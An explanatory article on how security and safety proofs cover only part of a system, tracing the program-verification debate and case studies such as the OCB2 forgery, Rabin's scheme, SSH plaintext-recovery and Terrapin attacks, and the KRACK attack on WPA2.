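# Overclaimed guarantees: when a security or safety proof covers only part of a system

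## What a proof about a system establishes

For more than fifty years, engineers and cryptographers have sometimes used mathematical proofs to support claims that a system is secure or safe, especially for cryptographic protocols and for kernels, the programs at the core of operating systems. Some researchers now want similar proofs for artificial intelligence. A guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof, that a system has a property. Every such proof has a limited scope, meaning the component, property, attackers and conditions it covers. An overclaim is a statement that is wider than the scope of its proof, or that is worded so that readers may take it that way. Overclaims don't require dishonesty or a mathematical mistake, and summarizing a careful theorem in one line is often enough to produce one.

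### From the theorem to the claim

Nearly all these guarantees share one logical form:

*Model M has property P against attackers A, given assumptions H.*

A security proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a certain property, given an attacker model and other assumptions. The property might be that nobody without the key learns anything about an encrypted message except its length. The attacker model specifies what an attacker can see, do and compute. The other assumptions are whatever else the proof needs, for example that nobody can predict the computer's random numbers. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) calls the result universal only in the sense that these properties hold within this model if these assumptions are met.

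Most readers see a shorter claim, that "the system is secure." Someone has to establish six more things before that claim follows from the theorem.

1. The proof contains no mistake.
2. The running system behaves as M does, in every respect that bears on P.
3. M describes the whole system and not one part of it. A proof about an encryption library does little for a user whose phone is recording every keystroke.
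4. P is what people mean by "secure".
5. Real attackers can do no more than A allows.
6. H is true wherever the system runs, and stays true after updates and repairs.

Mathematicians can check the proof for mistakes on their own. Everything else on the list concerns machines and people, and the evidence for it has to come from testing, measurement and judgement.

The model in a proof can differ from the real system for mundane reasons. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, give the example of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. Two cryptographers published a proof about it, but they first added a message to the protocol so that standard proof techniques would work. Their theorem therefore applies to a variant that nobody had deployed, and even experts cannot tell at a glance what it implies for the original.

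A proof can also leave out a property that matters. Researchers proved that Bitcoin's consensus protocol guarantees what they call safety and liveness. But Böhme points out that an attacker who splits the network can make its payment confirmations unreliable. Preventing this requires a further property called finality.

### Reductions and verified code

Cryptographers usually work with security reductions, which are proofs that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. For a signature scheme, a reduction might show how to turn any successful forger into a fast method of factoring large numbers. The conclusion depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved, and it covers the scheme only as a mathematical object. The cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that provable security essentially lets cryptographers "rule out all possible shortcuts, even ones we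 have not yet even imagined". Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote the remark as an example of treating a mathematical guarantee as a property of a real system. A real server may still leak its key through a side channel, which is physical or timing behaviour outside its intended outputs, such as taking slightly longer to answer for some keys than for others.

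The usual method for software and hardware is formal verification, which means proving that code or a design meets its specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. A computer usually checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code behaves as specified. A specification for a sorting routine would require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. If it omitted the requirement that the items be the same, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

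The verification boundary separates verified code from the unverified code that runs alongside it. In seL4, the code that starts the machine is unverified. The trusted computing base is broader and includes everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold for the running system, such as tools, hardware and the specification itself. It normally includes the compiler, because a faulty compiler can turn verified source code into an incorrect program. seL4's developers removed the compiler from their trusted computing base by also checking its output.

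### Three meanings of "secure"

Calling a system "secure" widens the claim further, because the word has several meanings. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three: the system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over some fixed period, every possible attack, or every attack open to attackers with specified powers of computation and observation. Many academics use the third meaning because it is the one a proof can support. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts assume the second. Specialists' own wording encourages this. A report from a US National Science Foundation workshop promised proofs that a system is "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The words in brackets limit the claim to attacks that the model describes, and a reader who skips them will think it covers every attack.

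The three meanings rest on an older distinction in the philosophy of science between deductive and empirical claims. A proof is deductive: its conclusion follows from axioms and definitions, and no observation can refute it. The claim that a particular machine will resist attack is empirical, so it rests on observation and can always turn out false. In a row-hammer attack, for example, an attacker repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows. Formal models of software exclude this possibility because in them a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. A successful row-hammer attack on a verified system therefore shows that the machine is insecure without revealing any error in the proof, since the theorem is still true of the model.

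Their other example is a few lines of code that read a table entry only after checking that it exists. One could prove, in a model of the processor's cache, that this code disturbs only the parts of the cache belonging to its own variables. Until January 2018, that proof would have seemed a good reason to believe the same of real processors. The Spectre attack then showed that many processors load entries before such checks finish, including entries they should never touch. Modellers can add this behaviour to the next model, but they cannot know whether another exotic processor feature will force a further revision a year later.

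Specialists know all this, and many list their assumptions carefully. Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy, which doesn't protect people who don't read it. On 19 February 2018 they found that Google returned over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "bug free". The second-highest result for a search on the seL4 proofs was the project's own page explaining why the proofs don't justify such descriptions. The count is crude, since it must include some pages that use the words to deny them, but it is still worth taking seriously as a sign of how the public reads the word "proof".

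Working out the conditions on a proof also takes substantial effort. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reported spending about a person-week on understanding seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Some conditions are unstated and follow only from what the model leaves out. Khakpour and colleagues proved that processes on a common type of ARM processor cannot leak information to one another. Their model records what each instruction does to registers, memory and a few other pieces of state, but it has no clock. The theorem therefore holds only against attackers who cannot measure time, and a reader can discover this from the model only by noticing what is missing from about 7,000 lines of definitions.

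Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions into three kinds, according to who, if anyone, can make them true:

| Kind of assumption | Who can make it true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assumptions | The operator, by configuring the system | Device interrupts are switched off, as seL4's information-flow proof requires |
| Expectations about attackers | Nobody on the defending side | The attacker cannot measure time |
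| Hypotheses about the domain | Nobody; engineers can only test them | Memory chips perform to their specification |

It is useful to distinguish these kinds of assumption because they fail in different ways. An operator who knows about an environmental assumption can meet it, but doing so has drawbacks. With interrupts off, for example, every device driver has to check its device repeatedly for new events. Expectations about attackers are open to misuse, because a researcher who can't complete a proof may be tempted to assume a weaker attacker. Hypotheses about the domain tend to look too obvious to write down, and row-hammer attacks succeed by violating one of these.

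Proofs also have commercial value even when buyers don't know what the theorem covers, so sellers have little reason to dwell on scope. Vendors use proofs to distinguish their products. Buyers, whether or not they believe in formal methods, use them as liability cover, reasoning that nobody loses a job for choosing the formally verified option. In standards committees, proponents cite proofs to argue for their proposals. Some government departments can buy only approved products, and the top level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating such products, requires a formally verified design.

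### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were arguing about what such proofs are worth before they had verified any substantial system. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, finding errors along the way. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would ever do this for them, so verification was "bound to fail". Separately, they objected that what people want from a program is informal while the program itself is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other, and no proof can cover that step.

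De Millo and colleagues then imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable or safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond those limits. Confidence in the proof can do harm if it leads designers to remove safeguards, which they named the Titanic effect. They cited the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. A statistician's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) supported them, drawing on ten years' experience of numerical software. It divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors, and a proof that code meets its specification can expose only the implementation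 bugs.

They wrongly expected that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for real software. By 2018, Murray and van Oorschot could list verified kernels, implementations of the protocol that protects web traffic, and a conference management system. The proofs are as unreadable as the three predicted, but software now checks them, so believing them no longer depends on people reading them. The objection about turning wishes into specifications still holds.

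The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that verification rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a causal system, and they can learn how that system behaves only through experience, which leaves uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* discusses the same contrast and notes that an abstract machine never overheats. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing program performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

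His main target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that deductive reasoning from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of "executing it in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise left out "in any given environment" when he reported on the quarrel, and a mathematician, Richard Dudley, wrote in to restore it. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and in a later reply to Dudley, answered that the missing words settle little, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

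Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) protested in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and others had promised this, if not in those words, and that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. Neither side defended the claim that a proof settles how a physical machine will behave.

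A reader learns nothing from the word "verified" without seeing the specification. *Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives an extreme example to refute the claim, taken literally, that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a worthless one-step proof shows that any program meets it.

Barwise argued that people on both sides were committing what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Once that distinction is made, verification looks like any other applied mathematics. It can't give certainty about the physical world, but it can justify considerable confidence where the model fits well, as models of computers usually do. He was more pessimistic about models of a computer system's users and surroundings. A program may compute its algorithm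 perfectly when the job needed a different one, and many of the bugs that reach users are of this sort.

Fetzer was right that a proof leaves doubt about the machine, but the lasting reply is that the proof moves that doubt. Herley and van Oorschot write that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that anyone looking for an attack must look among the assumptions. An auditor gains a lot by skipping the kernel's code and checking a short list of assumptions instead, but the gain depends on the list being complete. A missing clock, for example, is listed only if somebody has noticed it.

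### Wrong proofs and narrow proofs

A system with a published proof can still be attacked successfully for two reasons. The proof may be wrong, which leaves the theorem unproved and possibly false, or the proof may be right but the attacker did something outside its scope. The two cases differ in whether the attack stays within the model. If an attacker with only the powers that A allows breaks property P while every assumption in H holds, the theorem is false.

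OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering, came with a security proof that turned out to be flawed. The method dates from 2004 and entered an international standard in 2009. Cryptographers had studied it at length and widely believed it secure because of the proof, as Inoue and Minematsu (2018) note in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. The two were rereading the proof for educational purposes when they found what looked like a small flaw. They first tried to fix it, but ended up finding a way to forge messages. After asking for the encryption of a single, almost entirely known message, an attacker could produce a forged message that the receiver would accept as genuine. Their attack did not reveal the contents of messages, but within three weeks other cryptographers had extended it to recover complete plaintexts.

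The attacker only submitted messages and read the replies, which the attacker model allowed, and needed no timing measurements or faulty memory chips. The overclaim was, in effect, inside the proof, which applied a correct theorem about XEX*, one of OCB2's building blocks, outside the theorem's conditions. XEX* is secure only if the surrounding method obeys certain technical restrictions, and *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) showed that OCB2 does not always obey them. The attacks do not work on the related methods OCB1 and OCB3, and the paper proposed repairs to OCB2 with new proofs.

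The mistake in OCB2 survived for fourteen years even though the scheme was well studied, which counts against the view that a community of readers reliably catches errors. Similarly, in mathematics, Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw, as De Millo and colleagues recount. More readers or a machine-checked proof might have exposed the OCB2 error sooner. Neither would have helped against a row-hammer attack, because the proofs that such attacks bypass contain no error.

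## Attacks that cryptographic proofs left out of their models

The forgery against OCB2 exposed a mistake in a proof. In the attacks described next, the theorems are still correct, but the attackers succeed by doing something the formal model leaves out. The simplest case is an encryption scheme from 1979 whose security proof also shows how to break it.

### Rabin's scheme

Michael Rabin's *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979) proved that breaking its encryption scheme is as hard as factoring the public key. RSA, then two years old, had no such proof. The public key in Rabin's scheme is a number n, the product of two large primes that only the receiver knows. To encrypt a message x, a whole number smaller than n, the sender squares x and keeps the remainder after division by n. Decrypting means finding a square root of that remainder modulo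 n, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. There are usually four roots, so the receiver also needs a way to recognise the right one.

Rabin's reduction shows that anyone with a method for finding square roots modulo n, without knowing its two prime factors, could use it to factor n. They would choose a random x, square it, and give the method only the remainder modulo n. The method would return a root y. All four roots have the same remainder, so the method can't tell which one was x, and half of the time y is neither x nor n − x. In that case n divides (y − x)(y + x) but divides neither y − x nor y + x. Each of these two numbers must then be divisible by exactly one of the primes, so the greatest common divisor of y − x and n is a prime factor of n.

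For example, let n = 77 and x = 10. Then x² = 100, which is 23 modulo 77, and the square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, then gcd(45 − 10, 77) = 7, which gives the factorisation 7 × 11. The root 32 also works, since gcd(32 − 10, 77) = 11. The roots 10 and 67 don't reveal a factor, so the method has to be run again with another x.

These steps work no matter who supplies the root, and the legitimate receiver computes such roots to decrypt messages. Suppose an attacker can get the receiver to decrypt a number the attacker chose, perhaps because a server returns the decrypted text of any message it can't interpret. The attacker squares 10, sends 23, receives 45, and uses the same steps to get the private key. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it covers only attackers who hold the public key and intercept messages, not those who can also request decryptions,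 known as chosen-ciphertext attackers.

One countermeasure is to require some redundancy in every message, such as a repeated block of digits, and to refuse to return any root without it. The attacker then gets no useful reply for a random x. But the reduction also stops working, because a codebreaker who can recover only well-formed messages is no help in factoring n, as the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) notes. Some researchers once suspected that every scheme with a proof of this kind must be vulnerable to the matching attack. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest showed in "A 'Paradoxical' Solution to the Signature Problem" (1984) that this is not true of signature schemes, at least. Cryptographers came to treat resistance to chosen-ciphertext attack as a normal requirement for encryption, including in their work on real protocols.

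### The length field in SSH

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to and manage remote machines. The client and server first agree on secret keys in a handshake, then communicate over an encrypted channel. Each packet contains a four-byte packet length, a one-byte padding length, the message, and the padding. In the original design, the sender encrypts all of this and attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum computed over the unencrypted packet and a sequence number. Each side tracks the sequence number by counting packets and never transmits it. If an attacker deletes, repeats or reorders a packet, the receiver's number no longer matches the sender's, and the MAC check fails. Encrypting the packet length makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where each packet ends.

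Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found that the standard design did not meet a strict definition of secrecy, because an attacker who could choose some of the messages could tell which of two candidates a ciphertext contained. They proposed several small changes and proved the changed versions secure against chosen-ciphertext attackers. This property is defined by a game in which the attacker submits pairs of messages and receives encryptions of either all the left-hand messages or all the right-hand ones. The attacker may also submit ciphertexts for decryption, and at the end must guess left or right. The attacker's advantage is how far the probability of a correct guess is from one half. Bellare and colleagues modified the standard game so that the decryption routine keeps a sequence number and a replayed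 packet counts as an attack.

Three years later, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) described the result to programmers in an Internet draft. They wrote that if an SSH application adopted their recommended changes, its "symmetric cryptographic portion" would provably resist several attacks. These included reaction attacks, in which the attacker learns something from how the receiver responds to tampering.

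In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009) used a reaction attack to recover parts of messages from OpenSSH, which together with its derivatives made up more than 80 per cent of SSH implementations. The attack exploited the packet's length field. A server can't check the MAC until the whole packet has arrived, and it needs the length to determine when that has happened. It therefore decrypts the first block to read the length, and acts on the result before it has any evidence that the packet is genuine.

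The attacker copies the encrypted block they want to read from earlier in the conversation and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block, treats the first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that many bytes. The attacker then sends random blocks one at a time. Once the server has enough data, it checks the MAC, finds it wrong, and closes the connection with an error message. The number of bytes the server received before closing the connection gives the attacker the length, and so the first 32 bits of the decrypted block.

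The attacker must still convert those bits into the original text, because OpenSSH by default used cipher block chaining (CBC), which mixes each block with the one before it. To decrypt a block c, the receiver applies the cipher's decryption function D and combines the result with the preceding ciphertext block by bitwise exclusive-or (⊕). Let a be the block that originally preceded c, and b the block that precedes it after the attacker moves c. The original text was p = a ⊕ D(c), and the server computes p′ = b ⊕ D(c), so p = p′ ⊕ a ⊕ b. The attacker saw both a and b on the network and can therefore compute 32 bits of p from the 32 bits of p′.

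Against the bare design this always works, though on average the attacker must send 2²⁷ blocks, about two gigabytes. OpenSSH made it harder by checking the length for plausibility, as the standard advised, to stop attackers from tying up servers with absurd values. It rejected any length below 5 or above 2¹⁸ bytes, and then any length that did not fill a whole number of blocks. A failure at each stage looked different from outside:

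| Decrypted length | Approximate chance | What the attacker sees | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Nearly every time | An error message, then disconnection | Very little |
| In range | 2⁻¹⁴ | Disconnection without an error message, or silence | 14 bits |
| In range and a whole number of blocks | 2⁻¹⁸ | Silence while the server waits | 18 bits at once, 32 after counting blocks |

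The decrypted length is below 2¹⁸ only if its top 14 bits are all zero, which has a probability of one in 16,384 if the length is treated as a random 32-bit number. With 16-byte blocks, the other check also fixes the last four bits, so the probability of passing both is one in 262,144. The attacker then needs at most 2¹⁴ further blocks to learn the rest of the field.

Someone who guessed 14 bits would be right just as often, but this attacker knows when an attempt has worked and can therefore repeat it. Each failure ends the connection, so the attack mainly threatens secrets such as passwords that sit at the same position in every connection, especially if the client reconnects automatically. By timing the injections carefully, an attacker could recover 32 bits of a fixed secret within 2¹⁴ + 2⁴ = 16,400 connections.

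Albrecht, Paterson and Watson tested the attack on a server they had altered so that about a quarter of random lengths would pass the range check, and they reliably recovered 32 bits. On an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The 2⁻¹⁸ figure is therefore based on arithmetic and the test on the altered server. That evidence seems sufficient, since the alteration changed only the odds of passing the check.

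### Two omissions from the 2002 model

The decryption routine in the 2002 model took in a complete ciphertext and returned a complete answer, so an attacker could not send half a packet and observe the result, as one could with a real server. The model also omitted the length field and used a single error message for every kind of failure, while OpenSSH responded differently to different failures.

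Piecemeal delivery matters more, as an attack on SSH-$NPC shows. This variant uses CBC with a fresh random starting block for each packet, and Bellare and colleagues had proved it secure. Suppose the attacker chooses two messages that differ only in their second block, which begins with 32 zero bits in one and with the number 32 in the other. After seeing the encryption of one of them, the attacker sends the encrypted second block back as the start of a new packet. The server ends the connection immediately if it reads a length of zero, but waits if it reads a length of 32. The attacker can therefore tell the two messages apart every time, whereas the attacker's advantage was negligible in the 2002 game, which did not deliver packets in pieces. Making all error messages identical doesn't help, because the attacker only needs to see whether an error occurs.

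Albrecht and colleagues showed this by argument and did not run the attack on SSH-$NPC. Their argument assumes that programmers would add the variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way, though any server has to read the length before it can finish decrypting. The other variants proved secure in 2002 resist the attack. One of them uses counter mode, in which the sender combines the message with a stream of key-dependent bits. If the attacker moves a block, the server decrypts it with a different part of the stream, so the result has no known relation to the original text.

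The 2005 draft recommended counter mode to programmers, so its promise about reaction attacks held for those who followed the advice. However, *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) pointed out that the existing analysis gave no guarantee against such attacks, even for a mode that seemed to resist them. The draft's promise happened to be true for these users, but its proof did not cover it. An overclaim like this can survive for years because no failure prompts anyone to check its scope.

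### The repaired model and the newer modes

Paterson and Watson set out to give counter mode a proof that covered the missing behaviour. Their attacker can send ciphertext in fragments of any size. The decryption routine stores fragments in a buffer, decrypts the first block as soon as it is complete, reads the length, checks it, and then waits for the rest. It reports three distinguishable errors, one for a bad length, one for a bad MAC and one for a packet that it can't parse. For an attacker who makes at most 2³² encryption requests and 2³² attempts at decrypting a packet, they proved that

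*advantage against SSH ≤ 2 × (advantage in forging MACs) + 2 × (advantage in telling the cipher from a random function) + 4 × (advantage in telling the MAC function from a random function).*

If the cipher and the MAC are good, all three terms on the right are tiny, and so is the attacker's advantage. The theorem covers all attacks that use fragments and distinguishable errors, including versions that nobody has thought of. Paterson and Watson state in their conclusions that the result is specific to OpenSSH, because they had to include OpenSSH's own length limits to describe decryption this closely. The older theorem was about SSH in general, but it left out what servers do.

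The abstract of their paper says the 2009 attacks partially invalidate the 2002 analysis. The 2002 proofs were narrow rather than wrong. Nobody found an error in the argument about SSH-$NPC, but the attacks showed that its conclusion did not extend to a server on a network.

OpenSSH's developers had meanwhile made the two length-check failures look alike, which stopped the recovery of 14 bits but not of 32. In version 5.2 they added further defences and moved counter mode ahead of CBC in the default order. In 2016, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, by Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, described an attack on the repaired CBC code that times the server's MAC computation instead of counting bytes. The 2009 paper had warned that the stages of decryption take different amounts of time even when every failure produces the same message. The 2016 attack recovers only a little text, has a low probability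 of success, and requires the attacker to deliver data to the server very quickly.

The same study scanned the internet twice, in late 2015 and early 2016. The first scan found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the original attack more than six years after its publication, and about 20,000 more vulnerable to the timing version. It also found 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a lightweight alternative, that were vulnerable to a variant. The number of real sessions at risk is hard to know because the client's preferences decide which mode a connection uses, and the scans covered only servers.

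By then OpenSSH had acquired new encryption modes that nobody had analysed against fragmented delivery. One of them, ChaCha20-Poly1305, had become the default in 2015. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues worked out from the source code what three of the new modes did and proved them secure in a corrected model of fragmented decryption. They extended the model to cover integrity as well as secrecy, where integrity means that the receiver gets the stream of messages that the sender sent. They also listed properties that the modes lack. None of them hides packet boundaries from an attacker who interferes with traffic, and none meets a formal definition of resistance to denial of service. The modes still had a flaw that neither the proofs nor the list would have helped anyone find.

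### Terrapin and the starting value of a counter

Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, showed that an attacker between an SSH client and server can delete packets from the start of the encrypted channel without either side detecting it. The attack combines two details of SSH that look harmless separately. The sequence counters start at zero when the connection opens, count the unencrypted handshake messages, and do not reset when encryption begins. The server's signature on the handshake also covers only a fixed selection of the messages exchanged.

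Suppose the server has sent three handshake packets, so its next packet will be number 3. During the handshake, the attacker sends the client an extra packet of a type called IGNORE, which the standard requires every implementation to accept and disregard. The signature doesn't cover this packet, so the insertion goes undetected, but the client has now counted four packets and expects number 4 next. Once encryption begins, the server sends its first encrypted packet, number 3, and the attacker deletes it. The server then sends number 4, which the client expects, so the MAC check succeeds even though the first encrypted message is missing. The attacker can remove more messages by inserting more packets during the handshake.

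The attacker can't read anything this way, and the damage depends on what the deleted messages contained. In an ordinary session, the natural target is a message in which the server lists its optional features. Without it, a client may fall back on weaker signature algorithms or fail to turn on a defence against keystroke timing attacks that OpenSSH had just introduced. In AsyncSSH, a client and server library, an attacker could combine the attack with separate programming flaws to log a victim into an account the attacker controlled. On their website, Bäumer and colleagues answer "Probably not" to the question of whether administrators should drop everything to fix it.

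The attack always works against ChaCha20-Poly1305, which uses the sequence number directly in encryption. It works with some probability against CBC with the newer encrypt-then-MAC arrangement, in which the sender computes the MAC over the ciphertext. CBC with the original arrangement, which computes the MAC over the unencrypted packet, is not affected, because deleting a packet makes the first block of the next one decrypt to gibberish and the MAC check fails. In a scan of about 15 million servers, 71.6 per cent supported an affected mode and 63.2 per cent preferred one.

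ChaCha20-Poly1305 and encrypt-then-MAC were among the modes proved secure in 2016, including for integrity. Bäumer and colleagues later found that these proofs assume both counters start at zero when encryption begins. In SSH the counters have other values by then, and an attacker can increase the receiver's counter. The 2016 paper leaves out the pseudocode for the encryption schemes, so most readers never saw this assumption. It appears in the doctoral thesis that co-author Torben Hansen completed in 2020, and in a figure in the 2002 paper.

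The proofs assumed that the counters start at zero, but with small changes they still work if both sides start from the same number and no attacker can influence it. Bäumer and colleagues therefore suggested that SSH either reset the counters to zero when encryption begins or have both sides authenticate the full transcript of the handshake, which would force their counts to agree. OpenSSH adopted the reset, along with a rule that unexpected messages during the first handshake end the connection. This protection works only when client and server both support it. The developers were changing the program to fit the model, whereas in 2010 the researchers had revised the model instead.

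Researchers missed the counter problem even when they analysed the handshake and the channel together. Bergsma, Dowling and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Ciphersuite Security of the Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol*, proved a result about both phases under one definition, which required authentication in the handshake as well as secrecy and integrity in the channel. Cadé and Blanchet used a proof tool, CryptoVerif, that could not store a changing counter, so their model took sequence numbers as inputs that the attacker controlled. This gave the attacker more power over the counters than Terrapin requires, but Cadé and Blanchet were proving server authentication and the secrecy of the session key, and did not examine whether packets could go missing.

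Bäumer and colleagues say that finding such an attack automatically requires a single model that covers both the handshake and the channel, tracks the counters through both, treats each encryption mode separately, and includes messages that seem irrelevant, such as IGNORE.

### WPA2: two proofs and the gap between them

The same failure occurred in a purer form in Wi-Fi six years before Terrapin. Most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s used a security protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to confirm that both know the network's secret and to derive a fresh key for the session. The phone then installs the key, meaning it passes the key to the part of the system that encrypts data.

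Both the handshake and the data encryption in WPA2 had security proofs. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He et al., 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. WPA2 normally encrypts data with CCM, which *On the Security of CTR + CBC-MAC* (Jonsson, 2002) had proved secure. As is standard for such methods, the CCM proof requires that the sender never use the same nonce, a number that accompanies each encryption, twice with the same key. In WPA2, the nonce comes from a packet counter that restarts whenever the device installs a key.

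The condition exists because the key and nonce together determine the stream of bits that hides the message. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the sender uses it for both 1010 and 0011. The ciphertexts are 1100 and 0101. Their exclusive-or is 1001, the same as the exclusive-or of the two messages, because the stream cancels out. Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows or can guess one message can work out the other.

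In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) found that an attacker could make a device break the condition. The attack is known as KRACK.

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, replies with the fourth, installs the key and begins to send encrypted data, with nonces counting up from the start.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point, having heard nothing, sends the third message again, as the standard tells it to.
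3. The phone accepts the repeated message and installs the same key again. The packet counter goes back to its starting value, and the next packets reuse nonces that the phone has already used.

The attacker never learns the session key or impersonates anyone in the handshake, so everything that He and colleagues proved remains true. Jonsson's theorem also remains true, because it does not cover a sender who repeats a nonce. WPA2's security also required that the handshake never cause the encryption layer to repeat a nonce under one key, which nobody had proved. Vanhoef and Piessens attributed the gap to handshake proofs that did not model when a device should install the key. In a model of the handshake alone, receiving the third message twice is harmless because it only produces the same key again.

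Cryptographers use the term "composition" for combining separately proved parts. It requires each part to guarantee everything the next part assumes. The word "modular" in the title of the 2005 proof refers to this method. The parts it combined were stages of authentication and key exchange, so the proof did not cover data encryption.

Implementations varied in ways that a proof about the standard would not cover. Windows and iOS ignored the repeated third message, contrary to the standard, so they were not vulnerable to this form of the attack. The result was much worse on Android 6, where a widely used Wi-Fi program erased the key from memory after installing it. When the message was repeated, the program installed an all-zero key, which any attacker could use.

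Vendors issued patches, but for about three years nobody had a proof that the patched protocol was safe, and further variants of KRACK appeared in the meantime. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) modelled the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol model or proves that none exist. Their model covers the four-message handshake, a separate handshake for keys that a whole network shares, a sleep mode that can also reinstall keys, the encryption of data, and the interactions among these. It had to represent nonces and counters explicitly, because a repeated nonce does no harm in the many protocol models that treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. It was the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to find the KRACK attacks, and it yielded the first proof that the patched design prevents them.

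The model's ability to rediscover KRACK is good evidence of its quality, because a proof that the patched protocol is secure means little if the same model would have passed the unpatched one. Modellers can apply this check wherever a system has a known past attack, by removing the patch from the model and seeing whether the tool finds the attack. The check doesn't test anything beyond the mechanisms in the model. In 2021 Vanhoef published another set of attacks on Wi-Fi, called FragAttacks, some of which exploit flaws in how the standard splits and merges packets.

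### What messaging apps leave outside the proof

SSH and WPA2 have published standards that define the whole protocol, but the boundary of a messaging app is harder to draw. In *Mind the Gap*, Cohn-Gordon and Cremers (2017) compared what users of such apps might expect with what researchers had proved. They attributed the gaps to doubtful technical assumptions, compromises that developers make for reliability, and features that the analyses leave out.

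A proof about WhatsApp's encryption protocol typically assumes that each user starts with the other's genuine public key, but in practice the key comes from the company's server and few people check it with their contacts. If a contact changed phones while a message was waiting for delivery, WhatsApp would encrypt the message again for the new key and send it without first asking the sender, so that messages did not get lost. Somebody who controlled the server could in principle have abused this. Until 2021, the copies of conversations that many users kept in cloud storage had no end-to-end encryption, so a thief who obtained a copy did not need to attack the protocol.

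None of these is a flaw in the cryptographic core. A user who reads that researchers have proved an app's protocol secure cannot tell which of them the proof excludes. Cohn-Gordon and Cremers asked researchers to be more open about the restrictions of their analyses, arguing that restrictions are easier to remove once people understand them.

### Whether attacks make proofs better

Defenders of provable security can point to SSH as a success, because each published attack exposed a limit of the existing model, and the next model included the behaviour that the attack had used. The 2002 model added stored state for sequence numbers, and the 2010 model added fragments, the length field and several kinds of error. By 2016 the model also covered integrity under fragmented delivery. The researchers who discovered Terrapin have proposed adding an operation that lets the attacker change the stored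 state.

The strongest evidence for this view is that following a proof protected SSH better than patching did. OpenSSH 5.2 changed its CBC code to stop the 2009 attack, but a related attack succeeded in 2016. Servers that had switched to counter mode, as Paterson and Watson's work encouraged, were not vulnerable to the later attack. A written proof also makes a failure easier to diagnose. Once Terrapin was known, its discoverers could identify the exact assumption that SSH violated, and the fix was to make that assumption true.

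This record is weaker than it looks, though, because a proved mode can survive an attack for reasons its proof doesn't cover. Counter mode in its original arrangement is safe from Terrapin, but the 2010 model, like the others, assumed that attackers could not tamper with the counters, so its theorem doesn't explain why the mode resists. That model also had no clock, so it could not have ruled out the timing attack of 2016. The corrections came only from attackers who published, and they came late. The attack on SSH-$NPC came seven years after the 2002 proofs, and KRACK came twelve years after the proof of the WPA2 handshake. During those years, anyone who found the gap could have exploited it without disclosing it.

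A model repaired after an attack gives good reason to think that similar attacks will fail, but much less reason to think that new kinds of attack will fail too. Each new attack exploited an omission that nothing in the previous model could reveal.

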